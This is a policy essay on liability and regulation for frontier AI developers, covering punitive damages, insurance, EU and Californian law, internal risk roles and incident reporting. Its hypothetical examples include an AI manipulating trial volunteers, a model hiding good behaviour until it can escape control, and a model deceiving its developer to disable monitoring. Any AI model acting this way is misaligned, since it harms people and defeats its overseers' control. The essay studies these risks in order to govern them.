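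Even if every victim sues and wins, the developer expects to pay for only 2% of the harm. Suppose a safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion a year on average, but save the developer only $0.1 billion in expected payments. A developer that considered only its finances would reject the programme. The developer would also gain nothing from shrinking the possible catastrophe from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, because either sum would bankrupt it.

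Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, halving the risk halves a developer's expected payment, so the developer would spend up to $0.1 billion a year to do it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it would spend up to $0.2 billion a year on that care. This is still a small fraction of the $5 billion that halving the risk is worth.

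Real companies have motives that the one in the example lacks. Executives do not want to destroy their firm, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it stood to lose in court. These motives strengthen the incentive to prevent harm, but there is no reason to expect them to grow in proportion to the harm. A catastrophe could also cut the value of the developer's assets just when victims tried to claim them. Smaller harms do not pose this problem. A developer with $200 billion can pay for a $5 billion accident, so liability can still give it a strong reason to prevent one.

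### Near misses, insurance and pooled funds

Weil's proposed repair is for courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. These damages would charge the developer for the uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of a harm too large for any company or insurer to cover. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial has trouble finding volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system might pursue a larger goal by the same methods.

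Whether this works depends on how many of these "warning shots" occur for each catastrophe. Weil's rule of thumb is that 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe would let damages cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most anyone could insure. In the example above, $200 billion is the most the developer can pay, and one catastrophe is expected every 1,000 years:

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Expected frequency | Damages for each | Average payment per year |
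|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One a year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 50 | One every 20 years | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | One every 100 years | $200 billion (the maximum) | $2 billion |

The developer can face the full expected harm of $10 billion a year if there are at least 50 warning shots per catastrophe, but only $2 billion a year if there are ten.

The scheme is ingenious, but it is least reliable for the risk that worries Weil most. Weil acknowledges that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so there might be no warning shots. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that never occurred, and Weil concedes that researchers still have to develop methods for this. US constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards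 more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. A $10 billion award over injuries worth $5 million would be 2,000 times the compensation. Weil would consider requiring advance approval, as with new drugs, if warning shots turned out to be unlikely.

Compulsory insurance is a more familiar remedy. Full cover in the example would cost at least $10 billion a year. If the insurer could see that the safety programme halved the risk, it could cut the premium to $5 billion, and the developer would willingly spend $1 billion to save $5 billion. But Shavell showed that this depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the company is. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, full cover removes the company's financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance can make an accident more likely. It is far harder for an insurer to judge whether a developer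 has properly tested a model for deception than to check whether a factory has sprinklers.

No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim either, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. A smaller compulsory policy, of perhaps $20 billion, could still guarantee compensation for moderate disasters and give insurers a reason to study the risk. Shavell also considers letting only companies with large assets carry on a dangerous activity. For AI, that would come close to reserving frontier development for a few of the world's richest companies, which is the concern behind the entrenchment objection.

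Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators insure their own plants, and all contribute to a shared fund after an accident too large for that insurance. Kierans and colleagues note that the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The arrangement helps victims get money quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

Suppose ten developers like the one in the example formed a similar pool and pledged everything they owned. The fund would hold $2 trillion, enough to cover a fifth of the catastrophe. Each developer's expected payment would rise about tenfold, to $2 billion a year, because it would also pay for the others' disasters. That might make some of them reconsider being in the business. But a developer that halved its own risk would still save itself only $0.1 billion a year. The main improvement would be to give the other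 nine a financial reason to watch how careful it was.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI, because a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Kierans and colleagues are more favourable, and suggest that a cap could reward developers for adopting strict safety and documentation practices. Both points are compatible with the most relevant fact about the nuclear scheme, that Congress never relied on it to keep reactors safe. Operators also have to follow detailed safety regulations. Weil blames this combination for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the US, and adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make a frontier model safe. This is a strong argument against copying nuclear safety regulations, but a weaker one against requiring developers to investigate and limit their own risks.

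None of these changes makes liability sufficient for the largest harms. Chen et al. reach a similar result in a formal model of AI-powered products. In their model, raising liability above the actual harm could improve outcomes for ordinary losses, but regulation could do better at limiting extreme risks.

### What liability does to knowledge

Ramakrishnan expects that liability will also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because testing a model and finding a dangerous ability creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use later. Ramakrishnan considers this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover these risks.

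Sharkey expects the opposite and points to medicines. The US drug regulator has limited resources to watch 11,000 drugs on the market, and lawsuits have uncovered hazards that it missed. The threat of further suits gives manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring their drugs. But the law already requires drug companies to run clinical trials before they sell a drug and to watch for side effects afterwards, so they cannot choose to stay ignorant of the risks. The example shows that lawsuits can add to what regulation has already made companies reveal, but it gives much less reason to think that lawsuits alone would make an AI developer investigate the risks of its systems.

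Ramakrishnan and Sharkey both conclude that AI needs regulation as well as liability. This fits a broader result from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge, while companies may be unable to pay damages or may never be sued.

Combining regulation with liability creates a risk that juries will overrule expert regulators. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of the weedkiller Roundup, which has cost its makers more than $10 billion in settlements and payouts although US environmental regulators did not classify it as a cause of cancer. Courts could reduce this risk by treating compliance with recognised safety standards as evidence of reasonable care. That would protect careful developers somewhat, while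 still allowing courts to find a developer liable when a regulator may have misjudged the technology.

### Where liability law stands

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. In the hospital case, patients might have a claim if the model was defective, but the hospital would not.

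The directive also gives a manufacturer a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is the general state of knowledge rather than what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring published research. But developers produce much of the research on frontier models. If none of them investigates a danger, it may well remain undiscoverable, and all of them can then use the defence.

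According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and stricter rules may apply if it is a product. Most of the first lawsuits concern harm to individual users, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of them. These cases leave open how courts would treat a large attack on people who never used the model.

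California has come closest to a liability law aimed at catastrophes. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid them and let the state's attorney general sue for damages, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, left out liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

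Other proposals would go further. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). It would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If a court found both the developer and the small firm behind the coding assistant liable, and the firm went bankrupt, the hospital could then recover everything from the developer.

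The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would narrow liability instead. It would protect developers from certain lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish technical information about their models. Both Senate bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. They deal with who can sue and on what grounds, so neither would do much for the victims of a disaster that cost more than the developer owned.

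## Which company bears the duty, and who inside it

A law that puts duties on frontier developers has to define which companies count as frontier developers. The EU and California both start with training compute, but they set different thresholds and add different conditions. Particular people inside the company must then be responsible for carrying out the duty, because only people can run a test or hold back a release.

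### Compute, revenue and spending

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model passes that figure or it becomes clear that it will. It can become clear before training starts, because developers reserve chips in advance. The developer may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it cannot win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to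 the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) sets out two duties that only large developers have: publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

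California's AB 1 bill would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵, according to Mowshowitz. It would reserve its strongest requirements for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Spending is a better measure of size than revenue here, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a revenue test would count it as small.

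### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make a company's spending on research or computing the test for whether the law applies at all. Their main evidence is two OpenAI models from September 2024. o1 improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the vetoed SB 1047.

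They also doubt that regulators can define training compute cleanly, and ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data or run failed experiments. The Commission answered both questions in guidelines published eleven days after their paper. Compute used to generate data that the developer keeps private counts, even if the developer discards the data, but compute used for failed exploratory experiments does not. The guidelines also allow a developer's estimate to be off by as much as 30%. These answers are workable, but US states could choose different ones, and the same model could then be covered in California but not in New York.

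A rule about companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. But a small company with a dangerous model may spend too little to be covered. The table applies each test to four invented companies that sell their models in both the EU and California. The last column uses the $1 billion research budget that Ball and Ramakrishnan offered as an illustration.

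| Company | EU | SB 53 (large) | AB 1 (large) | $1 billion R&D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $10 billion revenue, $5 billion R&D | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion R&D | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
| Mid-sized lab: 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $800 million revenue, $300 million R&D | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
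| Efficient lab: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion R&D | Only if designated | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

AB 1 misses the efficient lab because it considers a company's spending only if the company exceeds the compute threshold. A law that applied to any company over either threshold would cover all four. It would also cover some companies whose models prove harmless, but the burden on them is small if the first duty is only to test the models and report the results.

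### When another company modifies the model

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the "provider", or developer, of the new version. The Commission applies this rule only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

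Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at 10²⁶. A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for further training exceeds it, so it has to notify the Commission and then assess and limit the systemic risks of its version. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays below it, although the same amount of compute would be five times the EU's threshold for new models.

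The answer changes if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret. A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the figure must instead use a third of the EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then become a provider with full duties. The rule also looks easy to avoid by splitting the training between companies. If two companies in turn each add 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model has received 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of new training, but neither company has crossed the threshold of a third of the original model's compute.

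SB 53 has no one-third rule. Under its enacted text, which AGORA archives, the test appears to be whether a company has itself used more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. The California and EU thresholds are therefore the same in this example. If the original model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the EU threshold would rise to 10²⁷, while California's would stay at 10²⁶.

A modification can be dangerous without using much compute. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). Fine-tuning a one-trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the line in the example. That much fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission defends the one-third rule partly by arguing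 that the original developer cannot foresee how modifications above that line will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original developer should foresee small modifications, including the removal of its own safeguards.

### Open weights, distilled models and internal use

A developer that publishes its model's weights remains the provider, and the website that hosts the files does not become one. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, attributes this exemption to the developer's loss of control after release. But the developer has complete control until release, which is a reason to concentrate its duties before then, for example by having it test the model with the safeguards removed.

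Distillation is a way of making a small model (the "student") by training it on the outputs of a large one (the "teacher"). Suppose a student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which a teacher with one trillion parameters wrote a tenth. The Commission's method would count the compute roughly as follows:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the teacher's trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ |
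| Training the teacher | Not counted |
| Total | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The student's training compute falls well below 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ to train and the student has inherited much of its skill. The Commission could still designate the student. If a developer distils its own model, the Commission may also treat the student as a later stage of the same model, because the guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly. An outsider that distils a rival's model faces less risk of this. This is the clearest case for a company-based test, provided the company is large.

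A model that nobody outside the company can use may fall outside the EU's duties, which depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses a model to screen European job applicants would be covered. One that uses a model only to help design its successor probably would not be, at least until it sold something that depended on that work. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments of internal use, and AB 1 would require an assessment before internal use begins. California's approach fits the danger better, since a model can escape control or attack outside systems before it has any customers.

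### Products built on someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products do not train frontier models. Teichmann divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (which build a model into a product) and deployers (which use the product in their work). In the EU, the model provider must give integrators documentation on what the model can and cannot do. An integrator whose product counts as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must also manage risk and arrange human oversight. A hospital or bank that deploys a high-risk product must follow its instructions and monitor its performance.

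The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that a company handle the tasks for which it has enough information, ability and opportunity to act, or has much more of these than others in the chain.

The invented hospital case shows why this usually leads to shared duties. The small firm behind the coding assistant knows which requests came from the same subscriber, so it is well placed to notice someone assembling an attack piece by piece. The developer may see only a single stream of requests from the firm, but it knows what its own hacking tests found, and only it can retrain the model. It would be sensible for the developer to warn the firm what to look for and for the firm to report suspicious accounts back. EU law requires the developer to give much of that warning, but it does little to make the firm report back, because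 a coding assistant is probably not a high-risk product.

Responsibility can also pass from the developer to a firm that builds on its model. If a developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU and the small firm sells its assistant there anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect. In effect, this bans the firm from selling the assistant in the EU, which is fair because the firm chose to ignore the restriction.

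### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. They must describe who holds them in their safety frameworks. Here is how an invented developer called Tarn, with 2,000 employees, might do it:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it at Tarn |
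|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners, assessing risks and checking progress | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

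Suppose Tarn has a new model that is good at writing attack software. The chief risk officer's team runs the hacking tests and reports the results. The head of research owns the risk, so they must add safeguards or delay the release. The risk committee questions both executives about whether the release fits the company's framework. Some months later, the head of internal audit checks whether the team ran the tests as the framework describes and whether the committee received the real results.

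It makes sense for the head of research to own the risk, even though they probably want to release the model more than anyone. They can change the model, and they would find it easy to treat safety as someone else's job if a separate team owned the risk.

People in these roles can do little without resources, so the Code requires companies to give them staff, money, information and computing capacity. Computing capacity is easy to overlook, but a chief risk officer who has to borrow chips from the research team can test only when that team can spare them. The Code also requires a healthy risk culture, in which the people who hold these roles take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". Staff should feel able to challenge decisions, and their incentives should not reward recklessness. A regulator will find it much harder to check a company's culture than to check who holds each role.

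The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarifying. As is usual in legal analysis, it examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers the EU law principles of proportionality (a requirement should not demand more than its aim justifies) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect). The report then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a detailed checklist for companies.

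These principles can conflict. A developer with 40 employees might want its head of research to serve as chief risk officer too. Proportionality favours allowing this, because a separate executive would be a large expense for so small a company. *Effet utile* weighs against it, because monitoring has little practical effect when people monitor themselves. The Code partly resolves the conflict. A company can normally be presumed to have complied only if the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, but small and medium-sized companies may use simpler arrangements. That concession is reasonable for most small companies but harder to justify for a small developer with a very capable model, since the risk depends on the model and not on the number of employees.

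### When one person holds two roles

Different combinations of roles fail in different ways. Suppose Tarn's head of research is also its chief risk officer, and a hacking test gives a borderline result three days before a planned release. The head of research can decide that the test was too strict, rerun it under easier conditions and record a pass. They could do this without being dishonest, because someone who has spent a year on a model will find reasons to believe the good result, and nobody else has the job of challenging those reasons.

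A chief risk officer who also heads internal audit is likely to miss flaws in their own work. For example, the risk team might test a model without the software tools that real attackers would connect to it. If the chief risk officer thought this was adequate when designing the test, they will probably think so again when auditing it.

A third problem arises when the chief executive chairs the risk committee. If the auditor finds that the chief executive overruled the risk team, the report goes to the chief executive. Other directors could still intervene if they heard about it. This combination is probably the most damaging, because it can make the other three roles ineffective even when different people hold them and do them well.

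### Internal audit

An internal auditor is an employee or contractor who checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers in charge of them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues trace the profession to the 1930s and note that it is now standard in listed companies and banks (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025). Commitment 8 requires someone to provide assurance but does not require an internal audit department. Companies can use employees, outside specialists or both.

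Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as security and monitoring) and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer, but a well-governed company can still have a dangerous model. At the time, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers were auditing their governance, although several already paid outsiders to test their models.

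It is hard to decide how often to audit companies that move this fast. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. Auditors could then examine whether Tarn's process works, but they could not stop a particular bad decision. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff who have to answer auditors' questions.

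Auditors also need sensitive information to do the job well, and each additional person with access to model weights or code is another security risk. Employees are safer in this respect than an outside firm but less independent, since the company controls their careers. The best compromise seems to be an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see. This still requires an independent board, because if the company's founder controls the board, the head of audit may in effect report to the founder.

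*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on many of the same features, including a risk officer with adequate resources, internal audit and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. These grades are useful for comparing promises, but they are based on what a company has written in its framework, so they cannot show whether the risk officer has ever delayed a release.

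### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know when these arrangements fail. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to silence covered employees, and from retaliating against them. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

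The protection has two gaps. First, "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in the sales department who comes across a suppressed test result may not qualify. Second, the narrow definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the hospital case, so a safety researcher who warned the attorney general about such attacks could have little protection unless the company had also broken a law. AB 1 would strengthen the whistleblower rules, and its broader definition of catastrophic risk could also help.

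In the EU, signatories to the Code agree not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower law to breaches of the Act. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission now runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build on their models. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An employee protected by these rules could have told the Commission about the break-in sooner.

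### Are executives personally answerable?

Individuals inside the company are mostly not answerable, at least to the public. The EU's fines and California's civil penalties fall on the developer, which in practice means the company. Commitment 8 makes named executives answerable to their board. The AI Office can read in the safety framework who is responsible for each risk, but that does not mean it can punish them.

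Other fields of law go further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. British banking rules require each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Tarn's table of roles already contains most of what a statement of responsibilities would need.

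A California bill introduced in December 2026 would impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The bill's definition of a developer would determine whether prosecutors could charge executives as well as companies.

Personal penalties would partly address the judgment-proof problem, because a head of research has a career and reputation to lose even if the company could never pay for the harm. But executives might protect themselves by writing less down, or the company might blame a chief risk officer who had no power to stop the release. The British approach handles both problems fairly well if regulators apply it to the risk owner. An executive who ordered the tests, recorded the results and acted on them would have a good defence even if the model later caused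 harm, while one who kept no records would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

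## The kinds of duty that laws impose

Naming a responsible company and responsible people inside it achieves little until the law says what they have to do. Frontier AI laws vary widely in what they require. California's current law mainly requires a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. A bill introduced there in December 2026 would let the state limit how much computing power a developer uses for research.

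### Three ways to write a safety rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply:

- A technology-based rule tells the company which equipment or method to use, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney.
- A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method open. A limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical is one example.
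- A management-based rule makes the company study its own risks and plan how to control them. US meat processors have worked under such a rule since the 1990s.

The meat rule shows how the management-based approach works. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which cannot detect most bacteria. Under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each plant has to analyse what could go wrong at every stage and identify the points where it can control a hazard. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any failure and keeps records. A plant that cooks chicken might choose its oven as a control point and set a minimum temperature. The department doesn't approve the plan in advance, but it can inspect the records and penalise a plant for an inadequate plan or for shipping contaminated food.

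### Why frontier laws regulate management

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the best kind of rule depends on what a regulator can find out cheaply. A technology-based rule works when companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly, because the regulator can identify one good method and require it. A performance-based rule works when the regulator can measure the harm. If the regulator can neither identify a good method nor measure the harm, a management-based rule may be the best option left.

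Frontier AI fits this last description fairly well. Nobody can measure the risk well, so a law that set a maximum for it would be very hard to enforce. Developers also replace their models and safeguards within months. The fit isn't perfect, because only a few companies train frontier models and they do it in broadly similar ways, so the speed of change is a better reason than differences between companies for not fixing a method in law.

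Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a fixed rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when that purpose is clear. For example, a ban on using racial data does not stop a model from using postcodes to discriminate by race. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects people only while someone holds the other end. They accept that a few fixed rules can be used alongside management-based regulation. A law could require chatbots to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm, and the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI.

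Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules. Researchers could count emissions and illnesses before and after those laws, but they cannot do the same for AI catastrophes, so a frontier AI law could fail for years without anyone noticing.

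Coglianese and Lazer distinguish laws that require companies to plan, laws that require them to carry out whatever they plan, and laws that require both, because a company may ignore a good plan or follow a poor one. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to write plans to use less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify the plans, but does not require companies to follow the plans or make them public. California's frontier law, by contrast, requires developers to publish and follow their plans but sets few requirements for the plans' quality.

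### Publishing a safety framework and following it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews both before releasing a model, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

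When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains the removals as fully as secrecy and security allow and keeps the full version for five years.

The enacted text in AGORA's archive lists four breaches for which a large developer can face a penalty:

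- It does not publish or send a required document.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.
- It does not report an incident.
- It does not comply with its own framework.

The last of these gives the act most of its force, because it turns a developer's promises into legal duties. But the developer can change those promises, as long as it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. A developer could drop a test from its framework on 1 March, release a model without running the test on 2 March, and announce the change on 31 March. California's attorney general might argue that the published version still applied on 2 March, but the act does not make this clear.

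In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no section of the act requires due care.

New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, covers the same ten topics, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The act also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

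The amendments followed Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They addressed it by copying California's SB 53, even though SB 53 barely specifies what a framework must achieve. The final act also left out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

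Illinois kept a requirement for yearly independent audits, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, skipping the yearly audit is a separate breach, even if the developer has fully followed its framework.

### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents gives the developer less discretion, because the law decides what to report and when. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

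When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an engineer finds logs on 1 June that strongly suggest a model deceived its developer to switch off monitoring, in a way that meets the definition of an incident. Investigators confirm it on 11 June. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 June. In California, the company could argue that it only "discovered" the incident on 11 June, making the report due by 26 June. The wording of the New York and Illinois laws removes a reason to investigate slowly.

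All three laws require every frontier developer to report, but their main penalty sections cover only large developers. A start-up with no revenue last year would have to report but would face no civil penalty under those sections if it did not. This is hard to defend, because a report takes little work to write.

Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a simple form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers pay attention to the harm they cause. Incident reports can serve that purpose, and the state also learns from them about dangers it would otherwise miss, but a duty to report does not require the developer to fix anything.

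### Assessing and reducing systemic risk

The EU goes further by requiring developers to act on what they find. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. This is still a management-based rule because developers choose most of the method, but they cannot comply by committing to very little.

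The Code of Practice turns these duties into ten commitments. Here is how Tarn, the invented developer with a model that is good at writing attack software, might carry them out:

1. Tarn writes a safety framework that covers the steps below, and keeps it up to date.
2. It identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, including cyberattacks, which the Code makes compulsory.
3. It analyses each risk. For cyberattacks, it gathers outside evidence, runs hacking tests, works out how an attack could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
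4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it set in advance, and decides whether to go ahead.
5. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or giving its full abilities only to vetted security firms.
6. It protects the model's weights from thieves, including its own staff.
7. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the risks, the tests and the reasons for releasing the model.
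8. It assigns responsibility for the risks to particular people.
9. It tracks and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health.
10. It keeps records, and publishes summaries of its framework and model report where this is needed to limit the risks.

The steps are listed in this order partly for convenience. If the risk is unacceptable at step 4, Tarn has to add safeguards and test the model again, perhaps several times. It also has to keep monitoring the model after release, since users may find abilities that the tests missed.

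Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show the AI Office that it meets the duties in Article 55 in another way. Suppose Tarn's tests show that its model can break into hospital networks, and Tarn releases it without safeguards because its framework does not call for any. Tarn would have followed its framework, as California requires, but it would have breached Article 55 in the EU because it did not mitigate a systemic risk it knew about.

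AB 1 would bring California law closer to EU law. According to Newsweek, it would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally.

### Taking reasonable care

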